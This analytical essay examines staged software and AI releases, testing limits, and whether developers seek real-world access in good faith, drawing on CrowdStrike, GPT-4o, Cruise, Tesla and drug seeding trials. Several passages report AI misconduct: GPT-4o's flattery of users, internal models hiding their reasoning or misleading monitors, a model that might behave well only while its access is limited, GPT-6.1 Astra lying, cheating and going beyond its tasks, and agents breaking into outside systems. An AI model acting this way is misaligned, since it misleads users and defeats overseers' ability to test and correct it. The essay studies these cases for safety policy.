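A staged release begins after the engineers' own tests. Google's chapter *Canarying Releases* describes the procedure for online services. Engineers install the new version on a small part of the service, the canary, and leave the old version on the rest, which serves as the control. An automatic system compares the two on a few measurements, such as the share of requests that fail and how long users wait. If the canary does clearly worse, the system stops the release and restores the old version, or alerts an engineer. Otherwise, the engineers expand the release and repeat the comparison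 until everyone has the new version.

The comparison works only if engineers measure the canary separately. If a new version handles 5% of the traffic and fails 20% of its requests, the failure rate across the whole service is about 1%, which engineers could mistake for ordinary noise. Google also warns against replacing the old version completely and comparing results before and after, because people may use a service very differently on a Monday than on a Sunday.

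Google reports that changes to software or settings trigger most of its incidents, and that a test environment never fully matches live traffic. At Meta, every such change must pass automatic health checks as it rolls out. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that these checks prevent a significant number of incidents each year that earlier tests had missed, but gives no figure. The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Chamley of Google Cloud. These companies built or sell the tools they describe, but their accounts support the critics' premise that some failures appear only in real use.

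Engineers also need a rule for stopping. They want to end a bad release within minutes, so they are tempted to keep checking the figures. If they run a standard statistical test with a 5% chance of a false alarm ten times as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to almost 20%. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes Netflix's solution, a test that keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit however often engineers look. Engineers stop the comparison when the new version proves worse, or when any remaining difference is too small to matter. The test also compares the whole range of results, because a new version can leave the average wait for a film unchanged while making the longest waits much longer.

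Engineers learn to ignore a check that often raises false alarms. Meta cut its false alarm rate from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year, partly by letting engineers test each check on old data.

The size of the canary limits what the comparison can detect. If a share *q* of users has the new version and the rest have the old one, the variance of the measured difference is proportional to *1/(q(1 − q))*, which is smallest when each version has half the users. With 1% on the new version, the variance is about 25 times larger than with an even split, so an effect must be about five times larger for engineers to detect it. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, therefore advised their colleagues at LinkedIn to use the earliest stages only to look for serious damage and, once the risk seemed small, to move quickly to an even split and stay there for at least a week.

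Xu and colleagues also give an example that supports critics of small trials. Suppose a change reduces revenue by 1%. A trial on 10% of users can't detect the loss even in two weeks, and by then the company has lost as much as it would in 1.4 days of a full release. A trial on half the users detects the loss in two days, after losing only one day's worth. "Running slower doesn't mean we are safer," they write. That is good advice when the possible harm is a little lost revenue, but a company that feared its update might erase people's files would have no reason to try it on half of them.

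### How many people a fault reaches

Suppose a company with 10 million users first releases a new version to 1% of them. A fault that affects one user in 10,000 will reach about 10 people before the company can stop it, compared with 1,000 in a full release.

| The fault strikes one user in | People affected at 1% (100,000 users) | At 10% (1 million) | At 100% (10 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
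| 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 million | probably none | 1 | 10 |

A fault that strikes one user in a million has about a 10% chance of appearing in the canary. It would probably be missed there and affect about 10 people after the full release. Adding a stage with a million users would raise the chance of seeing at least one case to 63%.

Engineers must also distinguish the new fault from problems the old version already had. If the old version never crashed, ten crashes in the canary would stand out. If the old version crashed for one user in 1,000, they would expect about 100 crashes even without the new fault, and chance alone would produce 110 or more about one time in six. To have an 80% chance of detecting the extra crashes, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they would need about 7% of all users in the canary.

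A permit that kept a company at 1% of users indefinitely would therefore leave some faults undiscovered, although those faults would harm few people while the cap lasted. They would become dangerous if the company then went straight from 1% to all users.

### The update that CrowdStrike did not stage

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs deep inside customers' computers to detect attacks. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update crashed Windows computers around the world, grounding airlines and disrupting hospitals. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected computers at 8.5 million. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected computers ran critical services.

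CrowdStrike already staged some of its updates. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of the program went first to its own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company did not stage the small files the program used to look for new kinds of attack. These files were part of a system designed to respond quickly to new threats.

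CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to one of these files. In February 2024 the company had introduced a template with 21 fields, but the program supplied values for only 20. The mismatch was harmless as long as a file accepted any value in the 21st field, because the program then never tried to read that value. All 12 automated test cases and a stress test in March used files of this kind, and the first four files that CrowdStrike sent to customers also accepted any value in that field.

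The July file required a particular value in the 21st field. The program tried to read that value, which didn't exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's engineers had built the automatic validator to expect 21 values, so it had approved the file.

The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that didn't revive the computers that had already crashed. Software is easy to reverse only if the computer still works well enough to accept the correction, so Microsoft published instructions for repairing the crashed computers by hand and sent hundreds of engineers to help customers. By 29 July, ten days later, about 99% of installations of the affected kind were back online.

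A canary release would have prevented most of the damage. The fault crashed computers so quickly that a release to 1% of them would have revealed it after about 85,000 crashes at most, and a few hundred computers would probably have been enough. CrowdStrike could also have found the fault without involving any customer, by testing a file that required a specific value in the last field. The four earlier files had run on customers' computers for months, which was falsely reassuring. None of them created the condition that caused the crash, so more exposure of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

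CrowdStrike now tests every field with specific values and has stopped the program from reading past the end of its data. SecurityWeek reported that one of the company's vice presidents told Congress it also releases the files to successively larger groups. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that customers can delay the files, and that the program can detect repeated crashes and put itself into a safe mode. Staging also creates a risk, because the last customers to receive a file wait longest for protection against a new attack. For a delay of a few hours, that risk is probably small compared with the risk of another outage like the one in July 2024.

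### The update that users liked

A canary release can include plenty of people and still miss a fault if the company measures the wrong thing. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people excessively, a fault researchers call *sycophancy*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

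The update's scores on OpenAI's standard tests were generally good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' unease and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The programmer Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake in the episode was giving its automated tests and user trials more weight than the testers' judgment.

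Users' approval had probably also helped cause the fault. OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding answers that score well on several measures, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new reward probably pushed the model towards flattery. The user trial then judged the model partly by the same kind of rating. A larger trial would have measured the model's popularity more precisely, making OpenAI more confident in a bad update.

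OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of the full release. On Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By then the update had reached a service with 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Restoring the previous version could not undo the advice the model had already given.

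Critics of testing limits can point out that wide use revealed a fault that the tests and a small trial had missed. OpenAI also says it learned how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which laboratory tests could hardly have shown. But the company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time and could have found the fault by testing for it before release, without exposing hundreds of millions of people. It has since decided to run such tests and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

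A short trial would also have been poorly suited to catching the slower effects of flattery, which users may enjoy on the first day but find harmful after several months. In a passage reproduced on OpenAI's user forum, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

### The case for iterative deployment

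OpenAI's general approach, which it calls *iterative deployment*, is to release a series of increasingly capable systems and use what it learns from each to make the next one safer. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that theory alone can't predict every problem, and that "we must test systems in the real world". After about two years of offering GPT-3 and other models to developers, OpenAI wrote that it had learned much more from deployment about how people misuse models, and how to make models safe, than it could have from research alone. For example, misuse often differed from what the company had feared most.

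Altman defended this approach again in November 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of several other organisations. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reported in *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026) that he called the break-ins lessons and said that confronting reality was the only known way to make the technology safe.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides better evidence. The company gave some of its staff access to a model that could work on its own for long periods, and monitored what it did. The model failed in ways that the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Data from use helped engineers change the system, an effect that most of the economic models leave out. Because OpenAI gathered those data from a small,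 monitored group inside the company, the episode is a strong argument against banning early trials but only a weak one for releasing a model widely in order to learn.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* praises OpenAI for explaining its thinking clearly but strongly disagrees with several of its key assumptions. In a passage quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy, OpenAI counts steady progress as a safety advantage because it lets society adapt. Iterative deployment works best if models improve in small steps, so that lessons from one still apply to the next. If a new model can do something that no earlier one could, its first serious failure may come without a milder one before it.

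A deeper objection from some AI researchers is that a sufficiently capable model could deceive the people testing it. One researcher quoted in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Mills's sources also say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give monitors a misleading account of it. Staged release works only if the measurements get worse when the system is unsafe. If a model behaves well while its access is limited and badly once it has more, each successful stage will make its developer more confident without good reason. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model doesn't answer this objection, because the company could see what that model was doing wrong.

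### Restricted and internal releases

Developers of the most capable models sometimes choose their first users for trustworthiness rather than at random. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, giving it to selected organisations so they could secure their software. In June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

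A restricted release of this kind gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have the same tool. However, it is a poor canary release, because security teams at trusted organisations don't behave like criminals. Anthropic can learn from their use how often the model makes mistakes in legitimate work, but little about how well its safeguards resist determined attackers. It could learn some of that by paying experts to attack the safeguards, and the rest only after the general release.

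Internal tests can also lead a company to withhold a model. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company required stronger safeguards before releasing it. Later that month, it withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Without a public release, researchers had reportedly found that the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive them and went beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

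By November 2026, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their strongest internal models could be released safely, according to more than two dozen people who spoke to Mills. Staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and some wanted the companies to stop training new ones. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, but warned, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

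Anthropic's warning is right. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Internal use can therefore harm outsiders, and it gives the developer less varied use to learn from than public release would. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment as a separate stage that needs its own testing and close monitoring. A permit that covered only public release would leave internal deployment entirely to the company.

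### Harms that escape the canary

Staged release works best when a fault appears quickly, the company is measuring it, the first users resemble the rest, and restoring the old version stops the harm. A change that makes a website crash usually meets all four conditions.

Slow harms are harder to catch because companies need to finish one release before starting the next. A team that releases software every day can't run each canary for a week. Some delayed faults still give early warning. A *memory leak*, for instance, makes a program use more and more memory until it fails. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) detected an increase in such failures almost immediately in a real canary test that split devices evenly between the old and new versions, because some devices ran out of memory long before others.

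To measure effects that take months to appear, LinkedIn sometimes kept a small group of users on the old version after everyone else had moved on, usually for more than a month. AI companies could do the same to learn whether a chatbot makes people lonelier or more dependent. But OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so it would have had to keep old versions running for the comparison. It would also have had to ask users about their lives, because a dependent user may look like a satisfied customer.

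Attackers make failure rates from the canary less reliable in a different way. A crash that affects one in a million users during the canary will probably affect about one in a million after release. But if one person publishes a way around a model's safeguards, thousands of others can use it the next day. An attacker who finds the weakness during the canary also has a good reason to keep it secret until the full release.

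Comparing users of a model's old and new versions can miss harm to people who use neither. If the new version helps fraudsters write more convincing messages, their targets may never have used it. Users of the old version will receive as many of those messages as users of the new one, so the comparison will show no difference. Google warns of a similar problem in ordinary software, where a faulty new version (the canary) can damage systems it shares with the old version (the control) and make both look equally bad.

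Staging also limits how many people can trigger a harm, but not how severe the harm is. If a model can help one user carry out a devastating attack, that user may be in the first 1% to get access. For such harms, the developer needs strong evidence that the model is safe before releasing it to anyone outside, and can't rely much on the first group being small.

A release is hardest to reverse when the developer publishes the model's *weights*, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Anyone can then copy the model and run it on their own computers. The developer can publish a corrected version, but can't make people switch to it or see what they do with the old one. If the developer first offers the model in stages on its own servers, it will find many ordinary faults. But people who have the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and use on the developer's servers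 won't show how dangerous it is after that. Later lessons can make the developer's next model safer, but copies of the old one will remain in use.

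## Evidence about motives on both sides

A company that asks for looser testing limits usually expects to make money from them, but its argument may still be right. Readers can check three of the argument's premises without considering who is making it: that some failures appear only in real use, that the limit prevents that use, and that no substitute provides the same information. The company's motive is relevant to the fourth premise, that developers would use the data to make the system safer.

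The wish for profit is weak evidence of a developer's motives, because a developer that fixes every fault wants revenue as much as one that fixes none. Behaviour is better evidence, especially when its only purpose is to learn about safety. Suppose a regulator thinks a company is as likely to be sincere about safety as not, and that 90% of sincere developers keep usable trial records, compared with 20% of the others. If the company keeps none, the chance that it is sincere falls from 50% to 11%. These percentages are invented, but lawsuits and investigations have produced real records of this kind.

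### Drug trials that served as advertising

While Frances Kelsey was holding up thalidomide at the FDA, William S. Merrell, later Richardson-Merrell, was already distributing it to American doctors. The company called this a clinical investigation and supplied more than 2.5 million doses to more than 1,200 doctors, about 2,000 each. *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US*, a history on a survivors' website, says that American companies' samples reached tens of thousands of patients, including hundreds of pregnant women. It quotes an October 1962 FDA memo, which concluded that Merrell's manual for salesmen revealed "a physician's sample promotion scheme rather than a bonafide investigational program".

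Bilinski and colleagues estimate that a trial with 50 women in early pregnancy would almost certainly have revealed the danger. Merrell's samples may well have reached that many women at the vulnerable stage. The company had almost complete freedom to try the drug on patients, but it kept poor records and nobody followed the women systematically, so it learned almost nothing about the drug's main danger. In 1962 the FDA wrongly said that none of the women who had taken the drug had so far had an affected baby. It eventually counted 17 affected babies born in the United States, nine of them to mothers who had received American samples, and the survivors believe there were more.

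Merck launched the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Lawsuits over the drug produced the first documentary evidence of a seeding trial. The trial, ADVANTAGE, compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in more than 5,500 patients at 600 sites. In *The ADVANTAGE seeding trial*, Hill, Ross and colleagues (2008) concluded from internal documents that Merck's marketing division had designed the study, handled its data and hidden its purpose from patients, doctors and ethics boards.

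*Bad seed?* (2008), an article for members of ethics boards, quotes some of the documents. One listed "accelerate uptake of Vioxx" as an objective. In another, an employee wrote that ADVANTAGE might be a seeding study, "but let's not call it that in our internal documents". Once the drug was on sale, Merck tracked how often the participating doctors prescribed it, according to NEJM Clinician.

Merck denies that ADVANTAGE was a seeding trial. Jonathan Edelman, a director at its research laboratories, said that the medical department had designed it and that the employee had misunderstood the term. He also said that each doctor recruited about ten patients, a normal number, rather than the planned six. The study's totals are consistent with ten. Hill and colleagues found the documents while working as paid consultants for people suing Merck. But Merck was already running VIGOR, a larger and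 better-designed trial of the same two drugs, so it is hard to see why Merck also needed ADVANTAGE for scientific reasons.

Harold Sox edited the journal that had published the results of the ADVANTAGE trial without knowing its marketing purpose. In *Seeding Trials*, Sox and Rennie (2008) suggest that ethics boards pay less attention to a company's intentions, which it can disguise, and more to whether the trial addresses an important question that earlier trials haven't settled. Such a trial may be worth running even if the company mainly wants to sell the drug. This approach is also sensible for AI field trials, because a regulator can assess a trial's question without access to the company's emails.

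STEPS, a 1990s study of the epilepsy drug gabapentin, would have failed that test. Its sponsor, Parke-Davis, recruited 772 doctors, many with little or no research experience, and limited each to about four patients. MDedge's *Details of 'Unethical' Gabapentin Trial Revealed* reports that an ethics board rejected the study twice because its measures were "too vague to allow any scientific conclusions". Sales representatives recorded data and promoted the drug during patients' appointments.

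The trial had no control group of patients, so it couldn't show reliably what gabapentin did. But Parke-Davis did compare the prescriptions of doctors in the study with those of a control group of neurologists outside it, and found an increase only among the participants. After an introductory briefing, the participants' gabapentin prescriptions rose by 38%. The company took more care to measure the effect on sales than the effect on patients. The researchers who described STEPS had worked as consultants in lawsuits against the company. Pfizer, which now owns Parke-Davis, replied that researchers had studied gabapentin widely for more than twenty years.

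Seeding trials are much harder to recognise without internal documents. Barbour, Burch and colleagues (2016), in *Characterisation of trials where marketing purposes have been influential in study design*, examined 194 drug trials published in leading medical journals in 2011 and judged that 41 had probably been shaped by marketing. These trials used a median of 171 centres, compared with 13 for the others, and enrolled far fewer patients at each. The difference is partly circular, because the researchers treated many small centres as a warning sign. The suspected trials often reported side effects better than the others, and a statistical analysis found no set of features that reliably identified them. The journals' editors disagreed that marketing had played a key part in any of the 41.

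### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The driverless car ran over her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over, reaching 7.7 miles per hour.

Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the car's sensors had lost track of the woman just before the impact. As a result, the software classified the crash as a side collision, for which it was programmed to pull over, instead of a frontal one, for which it would have made an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map made the software reject that position and keep driving. Exponent thought a human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting her either, but that an attentive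 one would not have continued without checking what had happened.

A Cruise engineer told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 the morning after the crash, and more than 100 employees knew of it before the company briefed officials that day. Notes from a preparatory meeting called it "the biggest issue". But at the meetings with NHTSA and California's DMV, Cruise's staff only played, or tried to play, a video of the crash and waited for questions. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, and a poor internet connection probably prevented the officials from seeing it clearly.

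This account comes from a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission. The firm blamed poor leadership and a preoccupation with correcting news stories that wrongly said the Cruise car had caused the first collision. It did not find that employees had set out to mislead officials, partly because they sent NHTSA the full video the same day. But it did not interview the officials, and it found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging.

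Cruise's written reports are harder to excuse. NHTSA's *Consent Order* shows that the company left the dragging out of its reports of 3 and 11 October and first described it on 3 November, ten days after the DMV suspended its permit. A review of its earlier crash reports found four more that needed extra detail, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. Quinn Emanuel says Cruise had made a paralegal mainly responsible for these reports, with little supervision from the company's lawyers.

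In 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge that it had given NHTSA a false record, intending to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. This admission goes further than Quinn Emanuel's findings, although companies sometimes accept a charge to avoid a trial. Cruise also paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports a $112,500 fine from the utilities commission.

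Cruise's engineers did use the data. They analysed the crash within a day, and about a month later the company recalled all 950 of its cars to update the software, according to Newsday. A developer can therefore learn from a failure while keeping it from the officials who decide whether the trial should continue. This is a serious problem for a limit that rises with evidence of safety, because the regulator relies on the developer for much of that evidence.

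In its order, NHTSA tried to solve the problem by requiring Cruise to report regularly on where and how far its cars drove, which software updates they received, and which traffic violations they committed. Cruise also had to report the safety benchmarks it would need to meet before expanding, and those that would make it cut back. There was little time to see whether the arrangement worked, because General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

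### Tesla's missing test miles

Tesla emphasizes its data more than almost any other developer. In a 2016 plan, its chief executive, Elon Musk, estimated that regulators worldwide would want about 6 billion miles of driving before approving self-driving cars, and wrote that Tesla's customers were supplying over 3 million miles a day. California now requires 50,000 miles in each testing phase for light vehicles, a distance Tesla's fleet covered every 24 minutes at that rate.

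But Tesla has reported hardly any autonomous test driving in California. Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026) found that the company had logged 562 miles since 2016, and none in the six years to 2025. Waymo logged more than 13 million test miles between 2014 and 2023. Uber refused to apply for a California permit in 2016, whereas Tesla held one for testing with a safety driver but barely used it. By February 2026, Tesla had not applied for the permits needed to run cars without a driver.

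Tesla may have gathered data in the state despite the zero. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) explains that companies don't report tests of systems below Level 3, the lowest level at which the car does all the driving for at least part of a trip. Tesla sells its "Full Self-Driving" software as driver assistance that the customer must supervise, so miles driven with it don't count. The count also excludes simulations and tests in other states, and Tesla runs a small robotaxi service in Austin, Texas.

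Even so, Tesla's position is awkward. If it can get the data it needs from customers' supervised driving, California's permit rules barely limit what it can learn. If it also needs to learn how its cars behave without a driver, it could have applied for a driverless testing permit after a modest amount of supervised testing. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has advised the DMV, told Reuters that "regulators are ready, and they are not". Musk has blamed California's "quite a long regulatory approval process", but he also told investors in October 2025 that Tesla was being cautious by choice.

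Tesla also objected to the draft of the state's new rules. It questioned the need for minimum mileage and for testing on California roads, and called the duties to report crashes and system failures "overly burdensome". The objection to local testing has some merit, since a company can learn a lot in Texas. The objection to reporting is harder to reconcile with arguing for access on the basis of data. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had reported some crashes months late. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection that it said it had fixed.

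Opposing a particular reporting requirement isn't always a bad sign, however. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Skepticism of Driverless Car Hype Is Warranted But Shouldn't Sacrifice Innovation* opposed California's disengagement reports because companies tested on different roads and in different ways, so their figures weren't comparable. The institute, which campaigns against regulation, also warned that the reports might encourage companies to test on easy roads. California's DMV later abandoned the reports for similar reasons, and now collects figures on hard braking, stranded vehicles and system failures. A developer that objects to a measure in good faith can likewise propose a better one.

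### Campaigns for wider access

The Right to Try Act shows that people can campaign for access without claiming that it will make anything safer. The Goldwater Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote a model bill, and 33 states had passed laws based on it by January 2017. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Right to Try* (2018), the institute wanted to remove the government from an individual's choice and to help patients get drugs. The Nation's *The ‘Right-to-Try’ Unproven Pharmaceuticals Is a Right-Wing Scheme* reports that groups connected to the Koch brothers, wealthy backers of libertarian causes, later joined the campaign.

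Pink Sheet's *Right to Try and PDUFA VI* lists drug companies among the opponents of a federal right-to-try law, along with most patient groups and former FDA officials.

The campaign gave little priority to collecting data. The Goldwater Institute acknowledged that most of the state laws had no central reporting, and defended them with the example of a Houston doctor who had treated nearly 100 cancer patients. *House to Vote Tuesday on ‘Right-to-Try’ Bill* (Brennan, 2018) describes a House bill that would have made companies publish how many requests they received and granted. But the House eventually passed the Senate's version, according to RAPS's *House Passes Bill Allowing Terminally Ill to Ask Companies to Use Experimental* (2018). This was probably partly because a different bill would have had to go back to the Senate.

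The final law requires only brief annual reports, which is why Right to Try yields so little information. It also protects manufacturers from liability, which gives them less reason to look for harm. Supporters argued openly for patients' freedom, so these provisions don't make their campaign dishonest. Defending such a law would be misleading only if it were presented as a way to learn about drugs.

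Self-driving car companies have long wanted a higher limit on exemptions from federal vehicle standards. The limit is still 2,500 vehicles a year. To get an exemption, a manufacturer must show that its vehicles are as safe as compliant ones and that the exemption is in the public interest, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026). A draft bill in Congress would raise the limit to 90,000, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*. If each car drove 100 miles a day, 2,500 cars would take about three years to cover the 275 million miles required by Kalra and Paddock's easiest test for deaths, while 90,000 cars would take about a month.

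That argument for the higher limit is weaker than it looks, because the limit applies to unusual vehicles, such as those without a steering wheel, not to self-driving software. Waymo can have nearly 4,500 driverless cars on the road because they keep ordinary controls and meet the standards. A developer can therefore gather as many miles as it likes in conventional cars. Raising the limit would mainly help companies build cheaper or roomier vehicles and learn about problems specific to them, such as how a remote assistant moves a stranded car that nobody can steer from inside.

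A related bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would speed up the rollout of self-driving cars nationwide. The industry's trade association praised it, and executives from Waymo and Tesla urged the Senate to allow faster deployment. Bloomberg Government's *AV Industry Boosts Lobbying While Congress Drafts Highway Bill* (2026) reports that the companies had been spending more on lobbying.

The bill would require some reporting. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the bill would replace NHTSA's current crash-reporting order with a national data repository. State and local agencies could use the repository but couldn't demand the same crash reports. A single set of reports would save companies work and make comparisons easier, if the reports were good enough.

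Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told a House subcommittee that the draft bill required less crash reporting than NHTSA already does and would let manufacturers hide the details of crashes (Brooks, 2026). He also objected that companies wouldn't have to submit their safety cases routinely, according to Smart Cities Dive. If Brooks is right, the bill would allow many more cars on the road while giving officials less information about each crash. That would weaken the safety argument for more exposure, which depends on good information about crashes.

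Opponents of these bills have interests too. During a similar dispute in 2021, trial lawyers joined safety groups in asking Congress to let NHTSA demand more data, and The Verge Today reports that people blamed the lawyers for an earlier bill's failure. Lawyers who sue car companies benefit from crash data and from laws that preserve the right to sue. But regulators could use the same data to find dangerous faults, so their request may still be good.

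### Limits that protect jobs, companies or officials

Limits on testing can also serve purposes other than safety. In 2023, California's legislature passed a bill, backed by the Teamsters union, that would have required a trained human operator in every self-driving vehicle over 10,001 pounds. It also called for a report, due in 2029 at the earliest, on the technology's effects on public safety and trucking jobs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill as unnecessary, and vetoed a similar one the next year. In 2025, Boston city councillors proposed requiring a human operator in every self-driving car, and the Teamsters supported the proposal, citing both safety and jobs.

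Many drivers sincerely fear that a 40-tonne truck with nobody aboard is dangerous, and they are also likely to lose work if it is safe. The simplest way to separate these concerns is to ask what evidence would persuade supporters of the limit to drop it. The limit is a safety measure if they would accept driverless trucks once the trucks had fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and a jobs policy if they would still want an operator aboard. Protecting jobs is a legitimate aim, but a legislature should weigh it openly against any lives the trucks might save.

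Developers can also learn more when the law requires an operator than when it bans testing. They can still drive any number of miles, although the operator will interrupt some failures and wages may keep the fleet small. California's former ban on heavy self-driving trucks was much stricter, because it applied even to trucks with a safety driver.

Strict rules may also protect established companies from new competitors. *Slowing down driverless cars would be a fatal mistake*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that restricting testing to private tracks would deprive companies of real-world data and keep newcomers out. The claim about newcomers is plausible because a good track is expensive.

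California's mileage rules are a small barrier for cars but a larger one for trucks, which must drive a million miles before commercial deployment. Two truck developers, Kodiak AI and PlusAI, welcomed the rules in CCJ's coverage. This suggests that some companies will accept extensive reporting in return for access. But a company that can afford to drive the miles may also be glad that a smaller rival can't, so its approval doesn't prove that the requirement is set at the right level.

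Officials have their own reason to be cautious. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, whom the Competitive Enterprise Institute quotes, argued that regulators fear approving something harmful more than delaying something useful. Newspapers can name the victims when a new drug injures hundreds of people, but when a delay in approval leads to thousands of deaths, nobody knows which patients would have survived.

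Henry Miller, who led the FDA's review of the first genetically engineered insulin, wrote in a memoir that his team was ready to recommend approval in 1982 after only four months. His supervisor refused to sign because such a quick decision would look bad if anything went wrong. Miller waited until the supervisor went on holiday and asked a more senior official, who approved the drug. This is one man's account, and he later became a prominent critic of the agency, but it describes an official giving fear of blame as a reason for delay.

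The Competitive Enterprise Institute also cites an estimate that a seven-year delay in approving beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, caused 45,000 to 70,000 preventable deaths in the United States. The institute doesn't mention that practolol, the drug that harmed British patients, was a beta blocker too. The estimate counts deaths from going without the drugs, and is not evidence that the delay made them more dangerous.

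Fear of blame doesn't always make officials slow. Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA rushed to approve drugs just before its deadlines when missing them threatened its funding. In August 2023, California's utilities commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour, although city officials objected that the cars were obstructing fire crews. Cruise's crash followed less than eight weeks later. Officials try to avoid whichever mistake is likely to hurt them more, so neither a regulator's caution nor a company's confidence is good evidence of how safe a system is.

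### Tests for a pretext

These cases suggest seven practical tests for a developer that says it needs more real-world use to make its system safer.

1. It states a question that the trial will answer.
2. It can explain why the trial needs its proposed scale.
3. It has tried safer substitutes first.
4. It has decided in advance what would make it stop.
5. It discloses failures promptly.
6. It can trace fixes to the data it collected.
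7. It accepts reporting in return for access.

ADVANTAGE does badly on the first test because Merck was already running a better trial on much the same subject. STEPS fails the second because no scientific question required 772 doctors with four patients each. Merrell's distribution of thalidomide fails nearly all the tests.

With small changes, the tests also apply to restrictions. People who defend a limit should be able to name the harm it prevents, explain why a milder limit wouldn't work, and say what evidence would lead them to relax it. The table applies the tests to Cruise around the time of its crash, to Tesla's plans for driverless cars in California, and to California's former ban on heavy self-driving trucks.

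| Test | Cruise, 2023 | Tesla in California, to February 2026 | California's truck ban, to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated question, or harm to prevent | Partly: it had safety benchmarks, but was running a paid service | No: it had not applied for a driverless trial | Partly: heavy trucks can do more damage, but the ban covered every use |
| Scale that fits | Doubtful: 950 cars, in a service built to grow | No: no reported test miles since 2019 | No: it excluded even one truck with a safety driver |
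| Substitutes, or milder limits, tried first | Partly: it used safety drivers first, but a track test with a dummy might have revealed the fault | Yes: shadow mode and supervised driving by customers | No: other states were already allowing supervised trucks |
| Rule for stopping, or for lifting the limit | Weak: it kept driving until the DMV suspended its permit | Not yet needed, with no driverless cars in the state | No: no set amount of evidence would have ended the ban |
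| Prompt disclosure | No: two reports left out the dragging | Doubtful: late crash reports led to a federal inquiry | No trucks, so no failures to disclose |
| Changes traceable to data | Yes: a recall and new software within about a month | Not from test driving in California | Only at the end: the new rules count miles from other states |
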